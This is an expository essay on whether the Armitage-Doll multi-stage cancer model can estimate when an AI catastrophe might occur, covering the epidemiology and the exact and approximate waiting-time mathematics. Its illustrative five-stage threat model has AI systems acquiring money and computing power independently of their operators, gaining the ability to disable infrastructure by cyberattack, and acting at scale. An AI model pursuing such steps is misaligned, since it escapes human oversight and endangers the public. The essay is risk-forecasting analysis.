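# Can a multi-stage Armitage-Doll model estimate when an AI catastrophe will occur?

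## The cancer model and the AI question it might answer

The Armitage-Doll model, which Peter Armitage and Richard Doll published in 1954, describes mathematically how cancer develops. In the model, a cell becomes cancerous after it undergoes several random changes one after another, which explains why cancer becomes much more common with age. The same mathematics applies to any failure that requires a fixed series of steps, provided the steps meet the model's assumptions.

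An AI catastrophe is an event in which people lose control of AI systems, or the systems fail, causing enormous and lasting harm. If several capabilities have to exist before that could happen, and each arrives at an unpredictable time, the cancer model gives a probability for every possible date on which the last capability arrives. Whether those probabilities are credible depends on assumptions that were fairly reasonable for stomach cancer in 1950 but may not be for AI.

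### A puzzle in the death rates

By the early 1950s researchers had noticed that cancer death rates rose roughly as the sixth power of age between about 25 and 74. Doubling the age multiplies such a rate by 2⁶, or 64, so a man of 70 was about 64 times as likely to die of cancer in a given year as a man of 35. J. C. Fisher and J. H. Hollomon found the pattern in 1951 for stomach cancer in American women. C. O. Nordling found it for all cancers combined in men in the United States, Britain, France and Norway.

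A single mutation could not easily produce this. Nordling (1953) pointed out in *A New Theory on the Cancer-inducing Mechanism* that if one mutation were enough, cancer would be about equally common at every age, once the first mutated cell had had time to grow into a tumour. Defenders of the single-mutation theory proposed a long latent period before diagnosis, but to reproduce the real curve for most carcinomas, that period had to average 70 years or more. It was also hard to see why it should last 9 years after X-rays and 40 years after sunlight.

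Nordling proposed that a human cell needs several successive mutations to become cancerous, probably about seven. If it needed only two, the number of cells with one mutation would grow in proportion to age as mutations accumulated, and any of these cells could acquire the second. The frequency of cancer should therefore also grow in proportion to age. If a cell needed three mutations, the frequency should grow as the square of age. Each further mutation raises the exponent by one, so with seven mutations the frequency should grow as the sixth power of age.

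Nordling also wrote that a cancer rate that stopped rising after some age would disprove the idea. In several countries the recorded rate did fall from about age 70. Nordling blamed the records. The fall appeared where officials attributed many deaths to "senility" or unknown causes, and adding about a quarter of those deaths to the cancer total restored the curve. This explanation is plausible, but it also conveniently protects the idea from the contrary evidence.

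Fisher and Hollomon's rival explanation was that a colony needed at least six or seven cancer cells to keep growing. This implied that cancer incidence would rise as the fifth or sixth power of the dose of a carcinogen, but experiments generally found incidence roughly proportional to dose. Seven successive changes could explain this if the carcinogen affected only one of them.

### Seventeen cancers in England and Wales

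Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The Age Distribution of Cancer and a Multi-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis*, tested Nordling's idea more stringently by separating cancers by site and sex. Using deaths recorded in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951, they plotted the logarithm of the death rate against the logarithm of age for every site with more than 1,000 deaths in each year. A power law appears on such a plot as a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Seventeen types of cancer qualified, counting men and women separately.

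Nine of them lay fairly close to a line with a slope of six. Armitage and Doll fitted these slopes:

| Site | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus | 6.26 | not in the sample |
| Stomach | 5.91 | 5.27 |
| Colon | 5.18 | 4.97 |
| Rectum | 5.62 | 5.03 |
| Pancreas | 5.76 | 6.48 |

The number of stages is one more than the slope, so slopes of 4.97 to 6.48 suggested six or seven successive changes, though Armitage and Doll warned that fewer stages could produce the same curve. They allowed each change to be any distinct and stable change of state, not necessarily a mutation. To explain the flatter slopes, they suggested that the population might contain a group unusually prone to cancer early in life. For cancers of the colon and rectum, one such group was people with polyposis coli, a condition in which the bowel grows many polyps.

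The other eight cancers were far from the line: lung, bladder and prostate in men, and lung, breast, ovary, cervix and body of the uterus in women. Armitage and Doll argued that the causes of these cancers had changed in strength over time, so the steps did not have constant rates. Hormones that vary over a lifetime influence cancers of the breast and reproductive organs. Some bladder cancers came from industrial exposures that began at different ages and lasted for different periods. Smoking had spread over the previous fifty years, so the oldest people in the data belonged to generations that had smoked less, and their lung cancer rates fell below the line. This shortfall disappears when one follows people born in the same few years.

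A theory that attributes its good fits to constant rates and its bad fits to changing ones is hard to refute with age curves alone. But doctors already had reasons to suspect that the causes of the badly fitting cancers had varied, so Armitage and Doll did not have to invent the variation to save the theory. AI development looks much more like lung cancer than stomach cancer in this respect, because its budgets and tools change.

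The 1954 paper also contains a check that does not use the slopes. Circumcision soon after birth protects almost completely against cancer of the penis, while circumcision in adolescence does not. If the first of seven changes can occur only while the foreskin is present, early exposure matters most, because a first change in childhood leaves the longest time for the other six. Armitage and Doll calculated that men circumcised between the ages of 6 and 16 should have 0.77 times the risk of uncircumcised men, and those circumcised between 17 and 35 should have 0.98 times. The observed figures were 0.67 and 0.96. However, only seven of the 100 patients had been circumcised, and Armitage and Doll thought the close match must be largely coincidence.

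Later work supports the general idea but raises problems with the details. Little (2010), in *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution*, reports that the formula fits many common adult cancers with five to seven stages, and that biologists have since gathered substantial evidence that cancer cells accumulate several changes. But when Moolgavkar and Luebeck fitted five-stage and six-stage versions to colon cancer, both fitted well only with mutation rates at least a hundred times higher than those measured in experiments. Part of that gap may close if a failure in any one of several genes can count as the same step. Still, the models fitted the timing of the cancers well even though their rates for the individual steps were badly wrong, or at least poorly defined.

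*The multistep pathogenic hypothesis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Foffani, Urso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an exponential curve fits the 1954 cancer data better than a power law. Exponential growth with age is the usual pattern when damage builds up continuously rather than in discrete steps. The cancer data favoured the power law by a factor of about 26, though the test was lenient because it used only the cancers that Armitage and Doll had already put in the matching group. The same comparison on three sets of data for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles, favoured the exponential by factors of roughly 9, 44 and 23,000. Some researchers had described ALS as a multi-step disease because a power law fitted the data well. The two curves are easy to confuse, because a power law fitted to perfectly exponential data over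 ages 27 to 57 still accounts for 98.9% of the variation.

Foffani and colleagues think the model lasted in cancer research because it explained much more than age curves. In mice, for example, two kinds of carcinogen produced tumours when given in one order but not the reverse. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on an AI catastrophe.

### Density, survival and hazard

The model makes a claim about hazard, which is easy to mix up with plain probability. Webster (2018), in *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems*, uses the standard definitions. The probability density f(t) is the chance per unit of time that the failure happens at time t, as judged from the start. Survival, S(t), is the chance that it has not happened by time t. The hazard h(t) is the chance per unit of time that the failure happens now, given that it has not happened yet, so that

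h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

Suppose a factory installs 1,000 pumps, and 100 fail in the first year, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. The density, taken a year at a time, is a new pump's chance of failing in each of those years, which is 10%, then 9%, then 8.1%. Survival is 90% after one year and 81% after two. The hazard is the chance that a pump still working at the start of a year fails during that year. It stays at 10%, because 100 of 1,000 pumps fail, then 90 of 900, then 81 of 810. Fewer pumps fail each year because fewer are left, so the falling number of failures doesn't mean the surviving pumps are getting safer.

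Hazards can be added up over time, but the total is higher than the probability of a catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives an example in a model of competing AI companies. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is lower because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already occurred.

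Armitage and Doll used cancer deaths as a stand-in for new cases. A cancer death rate is very nearly a hazard, since it divides the deaths at a given age by the number of people alive at that age. Any one type of cancer is also rare enough that survival stays close to 1, so the hazard and the density are almost equal, which simplifies the arithmetic. There is no similar table of deaths by age for AI because there is only one world, so anyone who wants a hazard has to build it from assumptions about the steps.

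### What the model assumes

Foffani and colleagues list seven features of the process that Armitage and Doll described. In slightly plainer words:

1. The disease results from several discrete changes, each of which is rare.
2. The changes are irreversible.
3. They must come in one particular order.
4. They occur independently. They may strike in any order, but only the right order causes the disease.
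5. The chance of a change during some interval depends on how long the interval is, and not on when it falls.
6. The waiting time for each step has an exponential distribution.
7. Everyone would eventually develop the disease, given an unlimited lifespan.

The third and fourth are a little hard to reconcile. For a chain of AI capabilities, the simplest reading is that the wait for each stage begins when the previous stage is complete, and that a long wait for one stage is no evidence about how long the next will take.

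The fifth and sixth assumptions are nearly the same, because a constant rate makes a waiting time exponential. If a stage is completed at a rate λ of 0.5 a year, the average wait is two years, and the chance of finishing within the next twelve months is 1 − e^(−0.5), about 39%. The chance is still 39% after five years without success, a property called memorylessness. This is natural for random chemical accidents in a cell but rather odd for a research programme, where people usually learn something from five years of failure.

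The seventh assumption follows from the others, since a step with a constant positive rate must eventually happen. It is harmless in cancer research because lifespans are limited and people die of other causes first. It matters much more in a forecast of AI catastrophe, because it sets the eventual probability of disaster at 100% before anyone has looked at any evidence. Rarity is the only assumption the chain doesn't need. Armitage and Doll needed it for their short formula, but there is an exact solution that doesn't require it.

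### A five-stage chain for AI

To put the AI question in this form, one has to name the stages. Here is one possible chain:

1. AI systems can do weeks of useful work without supervision.
2. AI systems carry out most AI research.
3. AI systems can acquire money and computing power independently of the people who run them.
4. AI systems have enough skill at cyberattack to disable infrastructure such as power grids.
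5. AI systems can act on a large scale in the physical world.

The baseline chain starts with none of the five stages complete and gives each a stage rate of 0.5 a year. The average wait is therefore two years per stage and ten years for all five. In the simplest version of the model, the catastrophe happens when the fifth stage is complete. The chain is only an illustration, and its numbers are round ones that keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates.

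*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that a human body has about 3 × 10¹³ cells, and that each mutation required for cancer would take far longer than a lifetime to appear in any particular cell. Cancer is common because so many cells are exposed to this very unlikely sequence. The baseline AI chain has a single "cell", the world, and each step takes a couple of years, so the chain is expected to finish within a few decades. The sixth-power curve for cancer describes the early part of an improbable process, so it does not carry over directly to AI.

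Real threat models often look quite different from an ordered chain. Even the order of these five stages is debatable, because a system that is good at cyberattack might use that skill to get money, which would put the fourth stage before the third. Gan's model has some danger all the way along, rather than none until the last stage is complete. The hazard rises with capability between two milestones, the automation of machine-learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, the milestones are 18 months apart and the rise is steep, with three quarters of the total hazard falling in the last three months.

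*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) departs further from the cancer model. It describes an accumulative route to disaster, in which many AI-driven disruptions, each serious only locally, gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock sets off a cascade of failures. The disruptions make one another worse, and no fixed list of steps has to be completed. If an AI catastrophe would happen this way, the right medical comparison may be ALS.

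No published work appears to apply the Armitage-Doll model by name to an AI catastrophe, but there are a few near precedents. Webster extends the model to failures of complex systems and to cascading disasters, such as a wildfire that makes a later mudslide far more likely. Hanson and colleagues point out that Brandon Carter's 1983 "hard steps" model of how intelligent life evolves is the same as the cancer model. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) models the routes to disaster for use in risk and decision analysis.

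*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest to the Armitage-Doll model in its mathematics, though it does not cite Armitage and Doll. It models an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until years of progress take months. The waiting times between improvements are exponentially distributed and tend to get shorter as the AI gets better. The date of the explosion therefore has a probability distribution. In one special case this is a Gamma distribution, and the total waiting time of the baseline chain also has a Gamma distribution. But an explosion in this sense is a rapid gain in capability and need not be a catastrophe, and Li and colleagues say that their numerical examples are not forecasts.

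## How stage waiting times add up

The baseline chain finishes after five waits, one for each stage. We can turn its stage rate of 0.5 a year into a probability for every date by starting with the distribution of a single wait and adding the other four one at a time.

### One wait

Take a stage with rate λ and cut time into many short intervals of length dt. In each interval the stage finishes with probability λ·dt, however long it has already taken. After n intervals, the chance that it still hasn't finished is (1 − λ·dt)ⁿ. As the intervals shrink, this approaches

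S(t) = e^(−λt),

where t = n·dt is the time that has passed. To finish at time t, the stage has to last until t and then end, so the density is the survival multiplied by the rate:

f(t) = λe^(−λt).

This is the exponential distribution. Its mean and standard deviation are both 1/λ, which is two years in the baseline chain. Waits for a single stage therefore vary widely, with half ending within 1.4 years and 8% lasting more than five.

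### From two waits to five

Now suppose that a second stage, with the same rate, begins when the first one ends, and that both are complete at exactly time t. The first must have ended at some earlier moment τ, and the second must have taken the remaining t − τ. The density for the pair comes from multiplying the two separate densities and adding up over every possible τ:

f₂(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λe^(−λτ) · λe^(−λ(t−τ)) dτ.

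An integral of this kind is a convolution. This one is unusually easy because τ cancels out of the exponents, leaving λ²e^(−λt) whatever τ is. Every way of dividing the time between the two stages is equally likely, so the integral only multiplies by t:

f₂(t) = λ²te^(−λt).

Convolving this with a third wait gives λ³(t²/2)e^(−λt). Each further stage contributes another factor of λ and raises the power of t by one, and for k stages the result is

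f(t) = λᵏt^(k−1)e^(−λt) / (k−1)!

where (k−1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k−1. This is the Erlang distribution.

The mean total wait is k/λ, since the means of the individual waits add. If the waits are independent, their variances add too, so the standard deviation is √k/λ. The baseline chain therefore takes ten years on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 years. Relative to the mean, this spread is less than half that of a single stage, because a long wait at one stage tends to offset a short wait at another. This offsetting depends entirely on the waits being independent. The density peaks at (k−1)/λ, or year 8, and the chain has a 50% chance of being complete by about year 9.3.

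Forecasts usually need the probability of finishing by a given date. The chance that exactly j stages are complete at time t, for any j below k, is e^(−λt)(λt)ʲ/j!. The chain has finished unless the number of complete stages is somewhere from 0 to k−1, so

P(finished by t) = 1 − e^(−λt)[1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

For the baseline chain at year 5, λt is 2.5. The sum in the brackets is 10.86, e^(−2.5) is 0.082, and their product is 0.89, which leaves an 11% chance that all five stages are complete. There is an 8% chance that no stage is complete, a 21% chance that exactly one is, 26% for two, 21% for three and 13% for four.

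The same formula gives a probability of only 0.02% by year 1. The first stage alone has a 39% chance of finishing in that time, but all five stages must finish, one after another. The probability rises to 56% by year 10 and 97% by year 20.

### Stages with different rates

There is no reason to expect every stage to have the same rate. Webster uses a more general framework in which each stage's waiting time can have any distribution, provided that the waits are independent. The main tool is the Laplace transform, which converts a function of time into a function of another variable, s, and turns convolution into multiplication. The transform of an exponential wait with rate λ is λ/(s + λ). The transform of a whole chain of exponential waits is the product of these fractions, one per stage, which must then be converted back into a function of time.

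With unequal rates the answer is the hypoexponential distribution. Suresh Moolgavkar published the exact solution for cancer in 1978, and for three stages it is

f(t) = λ₁λ₂λ₃ [ e^(−λ₁t)/((λ₂−λ₁)(λ₃−λ₁)) + e^(−λ₂t)/((λ₁−λ₂)(λ₃−λ₂)) + e^(−λ₃t)/((λ₁−λ₃)(λ₂−λ₃)) ].

This looks worse than it is. If the three stages have average waits of one, two and four years, it comes down to

f(t) = ⅓e^(−t) − e^(−t/2) + ⅔e^(−t/4).

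The formula divides by zero if two rates are equal, and nearly equal rates produce very large terms that almost cancel. The distribution itself is still well behaved, and Webster shows that it smoothly approaches the Erlang distribution as the rates become equal.

Swapping the rates of two stages doesn't change the distribution of the final date, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Suppose that one stage in a chain of five is very slow. If it comes first, nothing seems to happen for years and then the other four stages follow quickly, whereas if it comes last, the first four finish quickly and the world spends years one stage from catastrophe. The two orders would give very different warning, but the date of the catastrophe has the same distribution in both.

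Unequal rates change the spread of the total time. Suppose the five stages of the baseline chain had average waits of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 years. The mean is still ten years, but the standard deviation rises from 4.5 to 5.7 years because the longest wait contributes most of the variation. The chance of finishing by year 5 rises from 11% to 17%, and the chance of not having finished by year 20 rises from 3% to 6%. The average total time alone therefore doesn't determine these chances, though the two versions are close at year 10, when the chance of having finished is 56% with equal waits and 59% with unequal ones.

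A stage can also take a fixed length of time, as building a power station roughly does. Hanson and colleagues point out that a constant delay cuts the time available for the other stages. If the baseline chain also needed two years of unavoidable construction, its whole curve would move two years to the right. The probability by year 5 would drop from 11% to 2%, and the probability by year 10 from 56% to 37%.

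### The hazard levels off

The failure can happen only from the last stage, so the hazard is the rate of that stage multiplied by the chance that an unfinished chain has reached it. At year 5, an unfinished baseline chain has a 15% chance of being at its last stage, so the hazard is 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.075 a year. That chance rises to 40% by year 10 and 65% by year 20, which gives hazards of 0.20 and 0.32. The hazard approaches 0.5 but never passes it, because the chance cannot exceed 100%. An unfinished baseline chain therefore never has more than a 39% chance of ending in catastrophe within the next twelve months.

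When the rates differ, the hazard's ceiling is the rate of the slowest stage. In the three-stage example, the density is a sum of three exponentials, of which e^(−t/4) decays most slowly. After a few decades the density is almost exactly ⅔e^(−t/4) and the survival is almost exactly (8/3)e^(−t/4). Dividing the density by the survival gives a hazard of ¼, the rate of the four-year stage. The ceiling is the same wherever the slow stage comes in the sequence, because a chain that has gone on for an unusually long time has probably spent most of that time at the slowest stage, and the rate of leaving that stage limits how fast it can finish.

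The hazard in this model also never falls. *The multistage model of cancer development* (Ritter, Wilson and colleagues, 2003) proves that no choice of rates lets the exact model reproduce the steep drop in cancer incidence after about age 80 seen in American records. Producing the drop required an added assumption, such as that a large group of people is not susceptible or that old cells lose the ability to divide. A model in which the danger from AI peaks and then declines needs a similar added assumption.

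### The power-law approximation

The formula that made the model famous is much simpler than Moolgavkar's. Armitage and Doll gave a short proof of it that needs no integrals:

1. If λᵢt is very small, the chance that change number i has happened by time t is about λᵢt.
2. The chance that the first k−1 changes have all happened, in any order, is therefore about λ₁λ₂…λ₍ₖ₋₁₎t^(k−1).
3. Each change is equally likely to have come at any moment, so all (k−1)! possible orders are equally likely. Only one of them counts, so divide by (k−1)!.
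4. The last change then happens at rate λₖ.

The hazard is therefore

h(t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₖ · t^(k−1)/(k−1)!

This is the power-law approximation. It grows without limit, while the exact hazard levels off, so the two must part company at some point. With equal rates it is easy to see how far apart they are. The approximation is too high by a factor of

1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!,

the same sum that appears in the formula for the probability. At the very start the factor is 1. In the baseline chain it reaches 10.9 by year 5.

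| Year | Exact probability | Power-law probability | Exact hazard (per year) | Power-law hazard (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017% | 0.026% | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 0.37% | 0.83% | 0.0077 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 11% | 81% | 0.075 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 56% | 2,604% | 0.20 | 13 |

The power-law probabilities come from adding up the power-law hazard over time, which gives (λt)ᵏ/k!, and treating the total as a probability. By year 10 the total exceeds 100%, so the error is obvious. The 81% at year 5 is more likely to mislead because it looks plausible. Converting the added-up hazard H to a probability with 1 − e^(−H) keeps the answer below 100%, but it is still too high. The result at year 5 is then 56%, which the exact model doesn't reach until year 10.

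Ritter and colleagues give a test of when to trust the approximation. The first correction reduces the approximation by the fraction λ̄t, where λ̄ is the average of the stage rates, so keeping the error to about 10% requires λ̄t to stay below 0.1. In the baseline chain, this holds for about the first ten weeks, at the end of which the chance that all five stages are complete is about one in 13 million. By the end of the first year, the approximate hazard is already about 65% too high.

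The power-law approximation also fails when a stage is very fast. Suppose someone adds a sixth stage, lasting two weeks on average, to the baseline chain. The exact mean rises only from 10 years to about 10.04, but the power-law hazard at year 5 jumps from 0.81 to about 21 a year, as if adding a step made catastrophe 26 times more likely. This happens because the approximation treats the chance of completing the two-week stage as proportional to time over all five years, when that chance reached nearly 100% within a few months. Leaving fast stages out avoids the error. In an example with three slow stages and two others fifty times faster, Ritter and colleagues found that ignoring the fast ones changed the answer by only a few per cent.

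### Many cells, one world

Given these narrow limits, the approximation works for cancer only because any one cell is very unlikely to finish the sequence. Suppose six changes turn a cell cancerous, each at a rate of 0.001 a year. By age 70, λt is only 0.07, and a given cell has about a one in 6.5 billion chance of having undergone all six. The power law overstates that cell's hazard by only about 7%. If a tissue contains a billion such cells and they behave independently, the chance that at least one has finished is about 14%.

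The condition for using the power law applies to each cell, so a person can be at quite high risk without violating it. Adding cells raises the total hazard without moving any one cell further along its sequence, so the curve keeps its steep early shape. The approximation can therefore describe a disease that about 40% of people develop, according to Hanson and colleagues. In the example above, the density for one cell would peak after 5,000 years, so a human life covers only about the first 2% of the time before that peak.

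The power-law approximation is sometimes inaccurate even for cancer. In Moolgavkar's example, with a billion cells and six stages whose rates range from 0.0001 to 0.009 a year, it overstates the hazard at age 100 by roughly half. Yet when Ritter and colleagues generated artificial data from the exact model with these rates and fitted the usual straight line to the logarithms, they estimated 5.8 stages, close to the true six. A moderately large error in the level of the hazard therefore had little effect on the estimated shape of the curve.

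Epidemiologists could also tolerate errors in the level because they had millions of patients. They could count the deaths at each age and choose the constant in front of t^(k−1) to match, so they never needed to know the separate stage rates. A power law with a fitted constant can be accurate over the ages covered by the data.

There is only one world, so AI offers no such counts for fitting a constant, and only a small number of developers work at the frontier. Suppose that many independent developers each go through their own five-stage chain, and that the catastrophe happens when the first of them finishes. For the power law to be within 10% of the true hazard when the overall probability reached 56%, each developer's chance of having finished by then would have to be only one in 13 million, which would require about eleven million developers. With ten developers, the power law would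 still overstate the hazard almost ninefold at that point. Real developers also copy each other's methods, which makes them even less like separate cells.

A government wants to know when the chance of catastrophe will reach 5%, 20% or 50%, but the power law is accurate only while that chance is one in many millions. In the baseline chain, the chance reaches 5% just before year 4, when the power law already overstates the hazard about sevenfold. Multi-stage models of AI catastrophe should therefore use the exact formulas, which a spreadsheet can compute in a fraction of a second.

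Using the exact model also changes what we can infer from past delays. When completion is very unlikely, the steps that do get done tend to be evenly spaced, however hard each one is. Hanson and colleagues show that if all n hard steps happen to fit into a window of length T, each takes about T/(n+1) on average. For example, suppose two steps would normally take 1,000 and 100,000 years. In the rare cases where both finish within a century, each takes about 33 years on average, so we can't tell from their durations that one was a hundred times harder. In the baseline chain, stages have time to take their natural length, so the time a stage took is at least weak evidence about its rate.

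### Stages in any order

Everything so far assumes that work on a stage cannot begin until the previous stage is complete. Suppose instead that all five stages are under way from the start, each at the same rate of 0.5 a year, and the catastrophe happens when the last of them is complete, whichever that is. Webster's formula for this case is shorter than the ordered one. Each stage is complete by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), so the chance that all k are complete is

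P(finished by t) = (1 − e^(−λt))ᵏ.

The probability that all five stages are complete by year 5 is 0.918⁵, or 65%, compared with 11% for the ordered chain. The mean time to complete them falls from 10 years to about 4.6. On average, the first completion comes after 0.4 years, because all five stages are under way together and any of them can finish first. The next takes another 0.5 years, then 0.67, then 1, and the last takes 2.

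Requiring the stages to happen in a fixed order makes the most difference at the beginning. While λt is small, the chance of finishing all k stages is (λt)ᵏ if they can happen in any order and (λt)ᵏ/k! if the order is fixed, which is 120 times lower for five stages. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) applies the same mathematics to the origin of intelligent life and treats the effect of order as a factor of roughly one. This doesn't affect an argument about how the probability grows with time, because the exponent is the same either way, but it matters a great deal when estimating a date.

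Past data probably can't settle which version is right. Both versions often fit the same disease data, even though medicine has far more data than AI will ever have. Webster and Clarke (2022), in *Sporadic, late-onset, and multistage diseases*, fitted an ordered and an any-order model to the hospital records of more than 500,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health database. Of the 800 diseases they studied, the ordered model fitted 485, the any-order model fitted 466, and both fitted 450, though the two models usually needed different numbers of steps. Webster and Clarke concluded that a good fit does not prove that a disease has stages at all.

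In the any-order version, the waits between completions are exponential, with rates of 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 a year. An ordered chain with those five stage rates has exactly the same distribution of finishing dates. Even someone who could record the date of catastrophe in thousands of copies of the world could not tell from the dates which version had produced them.

Evidence about the mechanism can sometimes help identify the order of the stages when dates alone cannot. In *Mathematical modeling the order of driver gene mutations in colorectal cancer*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) considered all six orders in which changes to three genes, *APC*, *KRAS* and *TP53*, could occur. They compared the orders with forty years of American cancer data, and three of the six fitted well. They could distinguish between orders because they used outside knowledge of how each gene affects cell growth.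 Cells that have lost *APC* multiply at a net rate of 0.2 a year, those with an active *KRAS* mutation at 0.07, and those that have lost only *TP53* gain no advantage. An early change to *APC* therefore leaves many more cells in which the next change can happen. If each stage had a fixed rate regardless of what came before, this method could not distinguish the orders.

### Which structure fits AI capabilities?

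For AI, the equivalent outside knowledge is which capabilities depend on which. The five stages of the baseline chain look only partly ordered. AI systems probably have to be able to do weeks of useful work without supervision (the first stage) before they can carry out most AI research (the second). But cyberattack skill doesn't obviously have to come after automated research. Engineers can improve robots while other people work on software, and an AI system might learn to earn money before, during or after any of these developments.

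Webster's framework can handle such mixtures by treating a sequence of stages as one component of a larger any-order process, or the reverse. One plausible version of the baseline chain has the first stage come first and the other four proceed together once it is complete. With every stage rate still at 0.5 a year, the results fall between the two extremes:

| Structure | By year 1 | By year 5 | By year 10 | Mean |
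|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | 0.02% | 11% | 56% | 10 years |
| First stage, then the other four together | 0.3% | 41% | 89% | 6.2 years |
| Any order | 0.9% | 65% | 97% | 4.6 years |

If the stages after the first can occur in any order, the probability at year 5 nearly quadruples, even with the same number of stages and the same rates. This changes the estimate more than whether a stage takes two years or three.

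The any-order figures, however, assume that five projects running side by side each go as fast as one project running alone. Suppose instead that a fixed pool of researchers and computing power is divided equally among the unfinished stages, and that a stage with half the resources goes at half the rate. At the start, each of the five stages has a rate of 0.1 a year, so the combined rate is 0.5. Each time a stage finishes, its resources go to the remaining stages, which keeps the combined rate at 0.5 until the last stage is done. The total time therefore has the same Erlang distribution as the strictly ordered chain, with a mean of ten years, even though the stages have no required order.

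Which figures apply depends on how much progress on one capability takes resources away from the others. For mostly software-based skills, it probably doesn't take much, because developers train general-purpose models, and one training run can improve programming, research and security skills at the same time. That supports the faster figures, but it also means that the stages share a common cause and so are not really independent. Building robots and factories takes money and engineers away from other work, so the fifth stage is more likely to involve a slow, separate wait.

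If the five stages keep the same rates, no arrangement takes longer on average than strict order, because in strict order each stage has to wait for all the ones before it. The baseline chain's ten years is therefore the longest average time these rates allow, and any overlap between stages shortens it.

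## Can the number of stages be known?

Every probability so far is based on the assumption that the baseline chain has five stages. That number comes from a list of capabilities, and another analyst could reasonably list three or twelve. Cancer researchers had better evidence, a curve whose slope seemed to give the number of stages, but even that slope turned out to be much weaker evidence than it looked.

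### What counts as a stage

Armitage and Doll's model requires only that the changes be "specific and discrete", that each stage be stable, and that the changes occur in a fixed order.

A change is specific if observers can agree on what it is and whether it has happened. It is discrete if at any moment it either has happened or hasn't, since the formulas don't allow for a stage that is 70% complete. It is stable if it persists, so that the next stage can build on it. A mutation in a known gene nearly meets all three conditions, because a laboratory can read the gene's sequence and the cell passes the change on to its descendants.

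AI capabilities are usually stable, because developers rarely lose the ability to build something they have already built, but they are much less specific and discrete. In the second stage of the baseline chain, AI systems carry out most AI research. "Most" could refer to hours of work, the number of tasks or the value of the results, and a system might write nearly all of a laboratory's code while choosing few of its experiments. Suppose that AI's share of research tasks rises steadily from 20% to 80% over six years. The stage is complete in year 3 if "most" means half the tasks and in year 6 if it means 80%, but no distinct event marks either year. The steady rise also means that the wait is not exponential. When the share reaches 45%, the 50% mark is about six months away, whereas an unfinished exponential stage with a rate of 0.5 a year has an average of two years left, however long it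 has already lasted.

No event marks where one stage ends and the next begins, so an analyst can split or merge stages at will. The first two stages of the baseline chain could be merged, since a system that can work unsupervised for weeks could presumably spend those weeks on AI research. The fifth could be split into the design of capable robots and their mass production. If each stage still takes two years on average, the chance that the chain is complete by year 5 is 24% with four stages, 11% with the original five, and 4% with six.

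A more careful analyst would split a stage averaging two years into two stages averaging one year each, which keeps the average total the same but still changes the forecast. The single stage has a 4% chance of finishing within its first month, while the two consecutive stages have only a 0.3% chance of both finishing in that time. An exponential wait can't consist of two shorter exponential waits in a row, so choosing between one stage and two is a claim about the world, even if the analyst thinks of it as a matter of presentation.

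### What the count does to the forecast

Here are the results when the mean stays at ten years and only the number of equal stages changes:

| Stages | Average wait per stage | By year 1 | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 9.5% | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.8% | 26% | 59% | 91% |
| 5 | 2 years | 0.02% | 11% | 56% | 97% |
| 10 | 1 year | 0.00001% | 3% | 54% | 99.5% |

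Four analysts who assumed different numbers of stages but the same ten-year average would roughly agree on the probability of catastrophe by year 10. Their estimates for year 5 would differ by up to a factor of twelve, and those for year 1 would differ far more. With more stages, long and short waits are more likely to offset each other, so the standard deviation falls from 10 years with one stage to 3.2 years with ten. Describing the path to catastrophe in finer detail, with the average unchanged, therefore makes the next few years look safer even if the analyst has learned nothing new about the danger.

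The obvious remedy is to admit that k is uncertain and spread some probability over several values. Suppose a forecaster keeps the baseline rate of 0.5 a year for every stage, but gives a 10% weight to the possibility that only two stages are necessary and 90% to five. A two-stage chain has a 9% chance of finishing within a year, and a five-stage chain has a 0.017% chance. The weighted average is

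0.1 × 9.0% + 0.9 × 0.017% ≈ 0.92%,

which is about fifty times the risk from five stages alone. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the forecaster considers unlikely. Even a 0.2% weight on two stages would double the year-1 figure. The effect fades as the years go by, and the mixture gives 17% by year 5 instead of 11%, and 60% by year 10 instead of 56%.

Allowing for a longer chain as well doesn't cancel out this increase in early risk. If the forecaster gives 10% to two stages, 80% to five and 10% to eight, the average is still five stages and the probability by year 10 is still 56%. But the year-1 risk is again about fifty times the baseline, because moving probability from five stages to eight can only reduce a number that was already close to zero. Early risk depends almost entirely on the shortest chain that the forecaster takes seriously. A government worried about the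 next year or two would therefore learn much more by asking whether a catastrophe could happen in two stages than by asking how many stages there are on average.

### Different chains, the same curve

Armitage and Doll warned in 1954 that a slope of six does not necessarily mean seven stages. A process with fewer stages gives the same sixth-power curve if the rate of at least one change rises as some power of age. They also pointed out that deaths from cerebral haemorrhage, coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcer rise with age in a similar way, and they found it hard to believe that all these diseases had the same kind of mechanism.

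Webster gives the general rule. While completion is still unlikely, the density of each stage's waiting time is nearly equal to its hazard. Suppose that one stage has a hazard that grows as the power a of the time since it began, and that the next has a hazard that grows as the power b. The density for the pair is the same kind of convolution as before:

∫₀ᵗ τᵃ(t−τ)ᵇ dτ = constant × t^(a+b+1).

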